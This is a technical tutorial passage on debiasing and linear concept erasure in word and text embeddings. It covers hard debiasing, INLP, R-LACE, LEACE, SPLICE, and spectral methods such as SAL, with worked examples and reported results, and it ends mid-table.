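One example compares occupations along the line from "softball" to "football". "Receptionist" was one of the five occupations nearest the softball end, and gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball", as measured by β. For "pitcher", which has an obvious connection with softball, β was −1%. After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined the five nearest the softball end and "receptionist" dropped out, although "bookkeeper" stayed.

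A high percentage like this can come from a small effect. If two words have a similarity of only 0.09, a drop to 0.03 gives a β of 67%. When words have a lot in common apart from g, deleting g changes their similarity much less.

For example, let g = (1, 0, 0), nurse = (−0.4, 0.917, 0) and receptionist = (−0.5, 0.6, 0.624). All three have a length of about one.

1. Before removal, the similarity of the two jobs is (−0.4)(−0.5) + 0.917×0.6 + 0 = 0.75.
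2. Deleting the gender component leaves (0, 0.917, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.624), whose dot product is 0.55.
3. Scaling back to length one gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.693, 0.721), and the similarity is now 0.69.

Neither word has a gender component now, but they are still neighbours, and β is only 8%. In real embeddings the change is usually even smaller. Deletion lowers the dot product of two words by the product of their positions along g, which is less than 0.01 for two occupations on the same side with the average position of 0.08.

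The remaining 0.69 may reflect real similarities between the jobs or stereotypes that lie outside g, and β cannot separate the two. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that "nurse" stayed close to words like "receptionist" and "caregiver" after hard debiasing, and that a classifier could still recover the gender associations of supposedly neutral words.

### Which words to leave alone

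Hard debiasing needs a list of words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help them pick 218 such words by hand, including "queen", "beard" and "sperm". They then trained a classifier on these words and applied it to the rest of the 3-million-word embedding, which gave a list of 6,449 words.

The longer list was poor. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" on it. When they used it to debias word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, the method kept 80% of the stereotyped analogies it was meant to remove and only 16.5% of the strongly gendered but appropriate ones it was meant to preserve.

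They suggest replacing the list with a rule that uses a second direction, built from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife. The rule neutralises a word only if it lies further along this direction than along the ordinary gender direction. With the same deletion step, the rule kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. It may have had an advantage, because the stereotyped pairs that define its second direction are the same kind as those in the test.

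*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) needs no word list because it removes the gender direction from every word. It also does not equalise, so "man" keeps the extra senses that "woman" lacks, but "he" and "she" become almost synonyms. *OSCaR* (2020) argues that such projection also weakens valid associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "mother", which a program may need to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

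### Training gender into one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to separate gender during training. Their model, GN-GloVe, reserves one number in each vector for gender so that users can drop it. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues used the same idea a year later.

Training minimises the sum of three terms. One is GloVe's usual objective, which makes the vectors reflect how often words occur together. Another pushes the reserved numbers of male words ("waiter") and female words ("waitress") apart. The last applies to neutral words and penalises any gender component in the rest of the vector:

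J_E = Σ (v_g · w_a)², summed over the neutral words

Here w_a is the vector without its reserved number, and v_g is a gender direction that the program recalculates during training by averaging the differences between paired words.

This is only a penalty, so some gender remains. The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at keeping definitional gender. In a test of 440 questions, the program had to choose which of four word pairs best matched he–she. It chose the definitional pair, such as waiter–waitress, 97.7% of the time with GN-GloVe and 84.1% with hard-debiased GloVe. However, most of the definitional pairs had been used in training. On the 40 questions with pairs not used in training, the scores were 75% and 25%, but those questions covered only two such pairs.

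GN-GloVe requires training a new embedding. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon* (2020) points out that the method can't be used on pre-trained vectors.

### More than two groups

Race and religion have no single pair of opposites, so Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, replace pairs with larger sets. A set for religion might have one word each for Jews, Christians and Muslims. They subtract each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, pool the results, and take the first k principal components as the subspace to delete. Neutralising and equalising then work as before.

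The choice of k matters more for three religions than for gender. Three words minus their average can vary in two directions, so deleting only one may leave two of the groups easy to tell apart. The components are also harder to interpret. For gender, the sign of a word's position on the axis indicates male or female, but two signs can't distinguish three religions.

Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. They measured bias as the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between group words and words that should not be associated with them. The target was a distance of 1.

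| | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Every score moved towards 1, and soft debiasing did better than hard debiasing for gender and race. But an average over all groups can hide the differences between them. If "violent" is at distance 0.8 from one religion and 1.0 from another, and both distances grow by 0.1, the average reaches a perfect 1.0 but the gap stays at 0.2.

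The analogy in the title of Manzini and colleagues' paper is also wrong. Nissim and colleagues report that the query was run backwards, so the embedding had actually paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". Manzini and colleagues corrected the error in later versions.

Treating race and gender separately can also miss stereotypes about people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) tries to find a subspace for these combinations without new word lists.

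### What replaced word pairs

Deleting more directions from the same word pairs does not solve the problem. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove*, found that the first component accounts for nearly all the direct bias, and that removing more components distorts the embedding further. Transformers have also largely replaced static word embeddings. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises the early methods for applying the same deletion everywhere, even in sentences about a particular woman whose gender matters.

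Researchers still use word pairs to find a direction inside a language model quickly. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) feeds a model short texts such as "He is" and "She is", subtracts the resulting vectors and takes the first principal component, as in 2016. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) warns of a form of the old weakness in search models, where directions built this way may also affect how the model matches search terms to documents.

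The main successors to this removal method learn from labelled examples instead of word pairs. *Null It Out* (2020) repeatedly deletes the direction that a classifier relies on, and Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan later did the same for grammatical gender. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) still assumes that the unwanted information lies in a linear subspace, but extends this assumption from gender to any concept that linear methods can recover.

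## Projection fitted to labelled examples

Labelled examples help identify gender information that word pairs miss, as *Null It Out* showed in an experiment with GloVe vectors. The researchers labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the he − she direction as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. A classifier was still right 80.7% of the time after the researchers deleted ten directions defined by pairs such as woman–man, but only 54.4% of the time, slightly better than guessing, after they instead deleted ten directions learned from the labels.

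The ten pairs included she–he, so deleting the direction that had produced the labels was not enough. Words at the "he" end presumably share other features, such as subject matter, that a classifier can use instead.

### Train a classifier, delete its direction, repeat

The method that learned those ten directions is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A linear classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. For an attribute with two values, INLP works as follows:

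1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Delete that direction from every vector: x ← x − (x · w) w / (w · w). The classifier now gives every vector the same score, so it is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. If it beats always guessing the most common value, delete its direction too, and carry on until a new classifier fails.

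Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so deleting it can't bring back part of an earlier direction, as can happen with word pairs.

In the GloVe experiment, 35 rounds of projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85% accuracy, so *Null It Out* recommends using the altered vectors only as input to linear classifiers.

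Text embeddings took many more rounds. The researchers used 300 rounds for biographies embedded with BERT, a Google transformer whose vectors have 768 numbers. Those rounds removed more than a third of the dimensions to hide one attribute with two values.

They also noticed that an attribute can be unpredictable across a whole collection but still predictable within part of it, as gender might be among the nurses in the biographies. For the biographies, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

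### A game between a projection and a classifier

INLP deletes whichever direction the current classifier uses. That need not be the direction whose loss would hurt classifiers most. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* looks for the most damaging direction by setting up a minimax game:

min over w, max over P: Σ loss(z_i, w · P x_i)

Here z_i is the attribute of item i, w is the classifier's weights, and P is a projection that deletes k directions. One player chooses w to minimize the classifier's errors, and the other chooses P to maximize them. The user picks the smallest k for which the classifier fails to predict the attribute.

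The game is hard to solve directly because small adjustments to a projection don't usually give another projection. Halfway between deleting the first number of a vector and deleting the second is halving both, which deletes nothing. R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, permits these in-between matrices during the search. It allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues (the factors by which it shrinks its main directions) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of directions kept. It then repeats three steps:

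1. Hold P fixed and adjust w slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold w fixed and adjust P slightly to raise it.
3. Replace P with the nearest permitted matrix.

R-LACE's search ended close to a true projection on GloVe vectors. The researchers also tested R-LACE on BERT vectors of biographies, after compressing each vector to 300 numbers. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.5% of the time.

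| Method | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |

*Null It Out* concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. R-LACE stopped linear classifiers from predicting gender by deleting only one. INLP deleted 99 more, which lowered accuracy in predicting professions by seven points. Deleting one direction was also enough on GloVe, although nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender with over 90% accuracy.

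Deleting R-LACE's single learned direction also reduced gender association much more than deleting a direction derived from word pairs. In a WEAT comparing male and female names on mathematics and art, the effect size d was 1.57 before any removal, 1.56 after deleting the first principal component of ten word pairs, and 0.80 after deleting R-LACE's direction.

### Why one direction is enough

Belrose and colleagues (2023) explained this result in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness, if and only if all groups have the same average vector.

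Let z be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, let p be the share of items with z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the groups' average vectors. A linear classifier computes the score w · x + b from an item's vector x. Suppose we measure its error with a convex loss, which means that the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Squared error and the logistic loss are both convex.

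If both groups have the same average vector μ, a linear classifier's average score is w · μ + b in each group. Because the loss is convex, the average loss in each group is at least as high as it would be if every item got that score. No linear classifier can therefore have a lower average loss than the best constant score.

If the averages differ, some classifier does better. Start from the best constant guess, which gives every item probability p, and consider adding a little weight. For the logistic loss, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is

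E[(p − z) x] = p E[x] − E[z x] = −Cov(x, z)

Unless this covariance is zero, a small step from w = 0 in the direction of Cov(x, z) lowers the loss. The covariance is also just a rescaled difference between the averages:

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

In the earlier covariance example, the two tweets had an average vector of (3, 2) and the two bills had an average vector of (1, 2). The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0), which matches the covariances calculated there.

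No linear classifier beats a constant guess if and only if the groups have equal means, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the embedding x and the attribute z. A linear map P changes this covariance to P Cov(x, z), so P guards the attribute if and only if it maps the vector Cov(x, z) to zero. With k groups, at most k − 1 differences between means are independent, so deleting k − 1 directions is always enough.

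Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's vectors by deleting 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 directions, and a classifier could still predict the tags afterwards better than by always guessing the most common one.

The simplest way to use the theorem is to delete only the direction μ₁ − μ₀. Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this Mean Projection. In their tests, it guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP got better WEAT scores, but they consider it unlikely that the extra rounds removed subtler bias, because most of INLP's effects came after it had already achieved linear guarding.

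The extra deletions are a particular problem for researchers who remove a property from a language model to find out whether the model relies on it. If the model gets worse, the cause could be either the missing property or the loss of other information deleted with it. For this reason, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) recommends mean projection or LEACE over INLP.

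### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem rules out getting a useful linear classifier by minimising a convex loss, which is how people normally train one. A linear rule can still get more answers right than chance without lowering the loss. Suppose three men have positions −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three women have positions 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression gives the position no weight, yet the rule "below zero means a man" is right for four of the six people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUC: even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still rank one above the other.

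The guarantee also holds only on the texts used to fit the projection. A sample's averages differ slightly from the wider population's, so a small difference between groups can remain in new texts. He and colleagues calculate that, when the original signal is strong, the square of this remaining difference grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of labelled examples. They measure the difference after rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. With 768 dimensions, fitting on 1,000 labelled CVs would therefore leave a squared difference about ten times as large as fitting on 10,000. A probe tested on the fitting data can't detect this difference, because the projection guarantees that the probe will fail on that data.

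### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

The theorem specifies which direction to delete but not where the vectors should end up. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) deletes that direction while moving the vectors as little as possible on average.

Take an embedding of two uncorrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂, with averages of zero and variances of 4 and 2. Its covariance matrix is diag(4, 2). The attribute is coded +1 or −1, and each number has a covariance of 1 with it, so the direction to delete is (1, 1). We can do that by subtracting some multiple t of (1, 1) from each vector:

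new x = x − (1, 1) t, where t = a x₁ + b x₂

The covariance of t with the attribute is a + b, which leaves the new vectors with a covariance of (1, 1) × (1 − a − b). This is zero whenever a + b = 1. The mean squared distance that the vectors move is

2 E[t²] = 2(4a² + 2b²)

Orthogonal projection, as in Mean Projection, uses a = b = 1/2 and moves the vectors by 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3.0. The minimum is at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, so LEACE subtracts

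(1, 1) × (x₁ + 2x₂)/3

and moves the vectors by 2 × (4/9 + 8/9) = 2.67. Both leave zero covariance with the attribute.

LEACE gives x₂ twice the weight because x₂ has the same covariance with the attribute as x₁ but only half the variance, which makes it the better indicator. For the vector (2, −1), the two weighted terms cancel, so LEACE leaves the vector unchanged, whereas orthogonal projection moves it to (1.5, −1.5).

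Orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, which earlier researchers took as a reason to prefer it. LEACE can still move the points less on average, because guardedness doesn't require them to land on any particular line. Here, orthogonal projection puts them on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, while LEACE puts them on the closer line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. LEACE is therefore an oblique projection, which means it moves points at a slant to the line where they land.

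The general formula covers any number of dimensions and groups:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_c W (x − E[x]), with W = (Σ_xx^½)⁺

Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and the superscript + is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. P_c is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Σ_xz, where Σ_xz is the covariance between embeddings and attribute. In order, the formula does this:

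1. Subtract the average embedding.
2. Multiply by W. This is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of one and no two directions are correlated.
3. Keep only the part that lies along the whitened covariance with the attribute.
4. Undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original embedding.

In the example, whitening divides x₁ by 2 and x₂ by √2. The covariance (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.71), whose squared length is 0.75. The dot product of a whitened embedding with this vector is x₁/4 + x₂/2, and dividing by 0.75 gives (x₁ + 2x₂)/3, the multiple found above. Without whitening, step 3 would ignore variance and be an ordinary orthogonal projection, with equal weights on x₁ and x₂.

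INLP removes too much in the same example. A least-squares classifier also weights x₂ twice as heavily as x₁, so INLP would delete the direction (1, 2). The remaining covariance is (1, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 2) = (0.4, −0.2), which a second classifier can use. The second round then deletes the only direction left, and every vector becomes (0, 0). Both methods use the classifier's direction to decide how much to subtract, but INLP also subtracts along that direction, while LEACE subtracts along the difference between the group averages.

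LEACE needs no training, only averages and covariances that can be computed in one pass through the data. On BERT embeddings of biographies, Belrose and colleagues found it about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Once fitted, the map also works on new texts without labels, so an employer could apply it to a CV without asking for the applicant's gender.

It can also remove continuous quantities such as topic proportions. In that case the guarantee covers only least-squares regression, not every convex loss.

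### SPLICE: protecting a task label

LEACE makes the smallest change without knowing which information the user needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to protect a task label y, such as a person's profession. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the projection P that changes the embeddings least while satisfying

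P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

The first condition removes the embeddings' covariance with the attribute, as in LEACE, and the second leaves their covariance with the task unchanged. Holstege and colleagues renamed the method SPLINCE for the version published at NeurIPS, so both names appear in the literature.

Their Theorem 1 gives the solution for embeddings with an average of zero:

P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

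W is again the whitening matrix. The columns of U span all directions at right angles to the whitened attribute covariance. The columns of V span the whitened task covariance and the directions at right angles to both whitened covariances. A solution exists only if the two covariances share no direction. For example, if the task and a two-valued attribute had the same covariance direction, no map could both delete and keep it.

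Suppose a task label in the running example has covariance (1, 0) with the embedding. SPLICE must then send (1, 1) to zero and leave (1, 0) unchanged. In two dimensions, the only linear map that does both sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, 0).

| Method | New vector | Mean squared change | Covariance with attribute | Covariance with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (x₁ − x₂) × (0.5, −0.5) | 3.0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
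| LEACE | (x₁ − x₂) × (0.67, −0.33) | 2.67 | (0, 0) | (0.67, −0.33) |
| SPLICE | (x₁ − x₂) × (1, 0) | 4.0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

SPLICE moves the vectors further than either of the others because it also preserves the task's covariance. It gives the same result as LEACE only if the task and attribute covariances are at right angles after whitening, even if they already were before it. For example, a task covariance of (1, −1) is at right angles to the attribute covariance of (1, 1), but LEACE would still change it to (1.33, −0.67).

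### When the choice of projection makes no difference

All three new vectors in the table are multiples of x₁ − x₂. The methods represent that quantity differently, but they all keep the same information.

Theorem 2 of Holstege and colleagues generalises this. Suppose two projections remove the same directions, and someone fits a new model to the output of each. The model must depend on the embedding only through a weighted sum, as linear and logistic regression do, and its loss must have a unique minimum and no penalty on the weights. The two fitted models then make identical predictions for every item.

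This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected vectors, so the second model can undo the difference by changing its weights. For example, if the best score for the task is 3(x₁ − x₂), the weights that produce it are (3, −3) after orthogonal projection, (3.6, −1.8) after LEACE and (3, 0) after SPLICE.

The theorem removes much of the reason to compare these methods on task accuracy. If someone removes a two-valued attribute with Mean Projection and with LEACE, then refits an unpenalised logistic regression, any difference in accuracy comes from the fitting software. How much task information survives depends only on the removed directions, and the loss can be serious when the task and the attribute are correlated. Protecting the task's covariance, as SPLICE does, doesn't solve this, because under such a correlation SPLICE provably leaves the attribute linearly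 predictable among items with the same task label.

### When the choice still matters

**Regularization.** Most people fit classifiers with a penalty on large weights, usually the sum of their squares, and scikit-learn's logistic regression applies one by default. The three sets of weights above give the same score, but their penalties are 18 after orthogonal projection, 16.2 after LEACE and 9 after SPLICE. A penalised refit therefore shrinks the task score least after SPLICE. Holstege and colleagues expected SPLICE to outperform LEACE and SAL (a spectral method that deletes directions orthogonally) when the refit is penalised, and report that it did on biographies.

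If a model is frozen, its weights can't adjust to the projected vectors. A classifier that learned weights (1, 0) from the original vectors would compute 0.5(x₁ − x₂) after orthogonal projection, 0.67(x₁ − x₂) after LEACE and x₁ − x₂ after SPLICE. Language models are usually left frozen because retraining them is too expensive.

An experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests how large the effect can be. They removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several frozen language models, working from the first layer to the last so that each fit accounted for the earlier removals. They then measured the models' text prediction error in bits per byte. LLaMA 7B's error rose from 0.69 before removal to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than predicting each word from its overall frequency (2.90). Deleting the same number of random directions left the error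 at 0.69, so the loss of dimensions alone does not explain the damage.

SAL chooses its directions from the same kind of covariance, but it doesn't whiten the data or correct for the average embedding. The comparison can't isolate the effect of either difference, but it shows that methods with the same guarantee against linear classifiers can have very different effects on a model that has to use the altered vectors as they are.

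Search and clustering also use the vectors as they are, and no later fitting step corrects the distances they rely on. In the running example, two texts whose values of x₁ − x₂ differ by 1 are 0.71 apart after orthogonal projection, 0.75 apart after LEACE and 1 apart after SPLICE. In higher dimensions, the choice of method can also change which texts are nearest to each other. The choice therefore matters to a social scientist who clusters documents, but not to someone who fits an unpenalised classifier to the same vectors.

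## Spectral filtering

There are three kinds of "spectral" method for embeddings. The first deletes the directions along which the embeddings vary most, whatever those directions represent. The second deletes the directions that vary most with a labelled attribute such as gender. The third filters out either the slow or the fast changes in each number of a model's word vectors over the course of a text, without deleting any directions.

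### Deleting the directions with the most variance

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, noticed that all the vectors in a static word embedding share a large common part, their average μ. Its length is between a sixth and a half of a typical vector's. Even without μ, the vectors vary far more along about ten of their 300 directions than along the rest. Their method removes both features:

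1. Subtract μ from every vector.
2. Find the principal components of the results.
3. Delete the top D of them from every vector.

They suggest deleting about one component per hundred dimensions, and used D = 3 for word2vec and D = 2 for GloVe.

Subtracting the average can change cosines a great deal. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

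Spectral filtering removes the top principal components, whereas people normally keep those and discard the rest as noise. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two largely encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. The table shows some of their results. The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the analogy scores are percentages correct.

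| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, RG65 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Word similarity, rare words | 53.7 | 54.3 | 46.4 | 52.0 |
| Word similarity, SimLex-999 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 60.9 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 56.8 |
| Analogies | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |

Most of the improvement is in GloVe. Analogies barely change, probably because subtracting one word's vector from another already cancels the common part.

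In text classification, the processed vectors did better than the originals in 33 of the 40 combinations of dataset, embedding and neural network in the paper's table (the text says 34). Much of the average gain came from one network, whose accuracy on film reviews rose from 53% to 76%. Since guessing would score about 50%, that network had learned almost nothing from the original vectors. The researchers tried several values of D, from 0 to 4, for these tests.

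*On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (Raunak, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that the same processing made sentence classification and machine translation worse. It also showed that a component's variance poorly predicts its usefulness. GloVe's top 100 components hold 53% of the variance and its bottom 100 hold 10%, but each set gave 81.6% accuracy on one classification task.

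Both papers report that the method helps with similarity. A high-variance direction strongly affects cosine similarity whether or not it is relevant, so deleting it can help. A classifier can learn to ignore that direction, so deleting it helps less and may remove useful information.

Deleting top components is an unreliable way to remove a chosen attribute because the method doesn't use the attribute to choose them. In the earlier example, the tweets were (4, 3) and (2, 1) and the bills were (1, 3) and (1, 1). Their top principal component is (0.85, 0.53). Deleting it reduces the covariance with the source label only from 0.5 to 0.26, so a classifier can still use what remains. Subtracting the average doesn't help either, because it moves both groups by the same amount.

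### Deleting the directions that vary with a label

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, use labels to choose the directions. The "gold" in the title is the weak directions that most uses of matrix decomposition throw away and their method, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), keeps. Let x_i be an embedding and z_i its label, written as a vector, both with averages of zero. SAL has three steps:

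1. Compute the covariance between embeddings and labels: Ω = (1/n) Σ x_i z_iᵀ.
2. Split it by singular value decomposition: Ω = U Σ Vᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular directions, in descending order of covariance with the attribute. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on the diagonal of Σ give the size of that covariance.
3. Delete the first k directions from every embedding.

For the tweets and bills, u₁ is (1, 0), and deleting it reduces the covariance with the label to zero.

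The user chooses k by setting a threshold α and taking the smallest k for which σ₁/σ_{k+1} > α. This rule can delete too few directions, because linear guardedness requires deleting every direction with a non-zero singular value. With two groups there is only one such direction, and Holstege and colleagues note that SAL is then the same as Mean Projection.

It is therefore surprising that SAL needed two directions to remove gender from GloVe. Deleting one left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, and deleting the second reduced it to 50.2%. The likely reason is that the vectors were not centred. Suppose the average male-associated word is (5, 1), the average female-associated word is (5, −1), the groups are equally large, and the label has one column for each. Then

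Ω = ½ × [5 5; 1 −1]

and its singular values are 3.54 and 0.71. The first direction is (1, 0), which both groups share, and only the second, (0, 1), separates them. With α = 3, the rule would stop after the first and leave gender untouched. Subtracting the average embedding beforehand leaves (0, 1) as the only direction to delete.

### What SAL does to task accuracy

Shao and colleagues compared SAL with INLP, which repeatedly deletes a classifier's direction, on two tasks. The first was to classify tweets as positive or negative after removing the writer's ethnicity, inferred from the demographics of their neighbourhood. In the "80%" version of this task, writers of African American English wrote 80% of the positive training tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The second was to predict a person's profession from a biography after removing gender.

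The gap in the table is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognises a true case, such as labelling a surgeon as a surgeon. For professions, the gaps for all 28 are combined into one figure. SAL deleted two directions. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy: before | INLP | SAL | Gap: before | INLP | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 50% | 76 | 76 | 76 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
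| Sentiment, 80% | 72 | 52 | 72 | 40 | 1 | 18 |
| Profession, fastText | 75 | 71 | 76 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| Profession, BERT | 80 | 69 | 78 | 21 | 6 | 9 |

SAL kept nearly all of the accuracy. INLP's gap on the 80% tweets was 1 point only because its classifier was right 52% of the time, which is almost guessing, and guesses don't depend on the group.

SAL also worked better with few attribute labels. With ethnicity labels for 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets, sentiment accuracy stayed at 71% to 76% after SAL but fell to 57% to 59% after INLP. Fitting SAL took less than half a second on every task, while INLP took between 50 seconds and 100 minutes.

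These accuracies come from classifiers retrained on the altered vectors. For classifiers that can't be retrained, Shao and colleagues suggest blending the projected vectors with the originals, using λP + (1 − λ)I in place of the projection P. This shrinks the components along the chosen directions instead of deleting them. The blend limits an old classifier's use of gender but doesn't hide gender from a new one. At λ = 0.9, the components keep a tenth of their size, and a new classifier can recover the attribute with weights ten times larger on those directions.

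The benefits look smaller on newer embeddings. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAL reduced the gap on English biographies from 13.7 to 13.0 points with LLaMA-3.1-8B, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.0%. The same projection, fitted on English, did not reduce the gap on German biographies.

Pooling several languages before fitting doesn't fully solve that problem. Suppose the covariance with gender is (1, 0, 0) in English and (0, 1, 0) in French. The pooled covariance is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and deleting its direction leaves English with a covariance of (0.5, −0.5, 0), which a classifier can still use. The 2025 method therefore fits one projection on all the languages and additional projections on smaller groups or single languages.

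### The kernel version

SAL leaves nonlinear patterns alone. Even after it had deleted 30 directions from GloVe, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender.

Suppose that along some direction men are at −2 and 2 and women are at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so the position has no covariance with gender. Its square does, because it is 4 for men and 1 for women. Kernel SAL (kSAL) looks for covariance in a longer list of features that includes such squares and products. It never writes the list out, because a formula called a kernel gives the dot product of two such lists directly from the original vectors. The polynomial kernel in the paper is

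K(x, x') = (1 + x · x')²

On GloVe, deleting two directions in this larger space reduced the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel from 99.9% to 44.5%. With another common kernel, the radial basis function, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 50.2%.

The method protects only against patterns that the chosen kernel can express. It also compares every pair of texts, so Shao and colleagues cut the training data to 15,000 examples, on which the method took about five hours to run. On biographies, with the polynomial kernel, accuracy stayed at 77% and the gap fell from 33 to 25 points. With the radial kernel, accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, but the gap widened from 23 to 31 points.

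### When nobody knows which label belongs to which text

An employer may know that 40% of applicants are women without knowing which ones. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, extended SAL to such cases. Their method, AMSAL, starts by assigning labels to texts at random and then alternates between two steps:

1. Run SAL's decomposition as if the current labels were correct.
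2. Reassign the labels to fit the resulting directions as closely as possible, while keeping each label's share near its known value.

This can work because the true labels usually produce larger singular values than shuffled labels do. AMSAL deletes the leading directions after at most a hundred rounds.

AMSAL labelled every word in the GloVe test correctly, but Shao and colleagues call that dataset trivial because its words come from the two ends of the he − she direction. AMSAL assigned the right gender to 85% of biographies with BERT embeddings and about 55% with fastText. Even with the true labels, SAL reduced the BERT gap from 20 to 18 points, far less than in the 2022 paper. The later experiment fitted its projections on 30,000 biographies, which may explain part of the difference.

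AMSAL can also find the wrong attribute. On tweets with equal numbers of each ethnicity and each sentiment, the labels it assigned matched ethnicity only 55% to 59% of the time but matched sentiment 74% to 76%. AMSAL then removed sentiment information, and sentiment accuracy fell from 77% to 52%. SAL, which used the true ethnicity labels, kept sentiment accuracy at 76%.

Shao and colleagues report that the problem eased when 80% of the tweets had one sentiment, because the two attributes then had different proportions. AMSAL still reduced the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.66 to 0.49, compared with 0.44 for giving every tweet the same label. They advise checking whether the assigned labels match the task's labels before deleting anything.

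### Filtering changes along the text

*Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) filters embeddings by how quickly their values change from token to token. BERT produces one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The values at one position in those vectors, read token by token, form a signal, much like a sound recording. A text's topic changes slowly, so it should show up in the signal's slow changes, while parts of speech change from word to word.

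The discrete cosine transform splits a signal x₀, …, x_{N−1} into waves of different frequencies:

f_k = Σ x_n cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k], for k = 0, …, N − 1

f₀ is the sum of the values, and higher k means faster waves. A low-pass filter sets the coefficients above some k to zero and reverses the transform. A high-pass filter does this to the coefficients below it.

Suppose a number takes the values 6, 2, 4 and 0 over four tokens. Its discrete cosine transform coefficients are 12, 4.78, 0 and 4.14. Keeping only the first two gives the low-pass signal, and keeping only the last two gives the high-pass signal.

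| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Low-pass | 5.21 | 3.91 | 2.09 | 0.79 |
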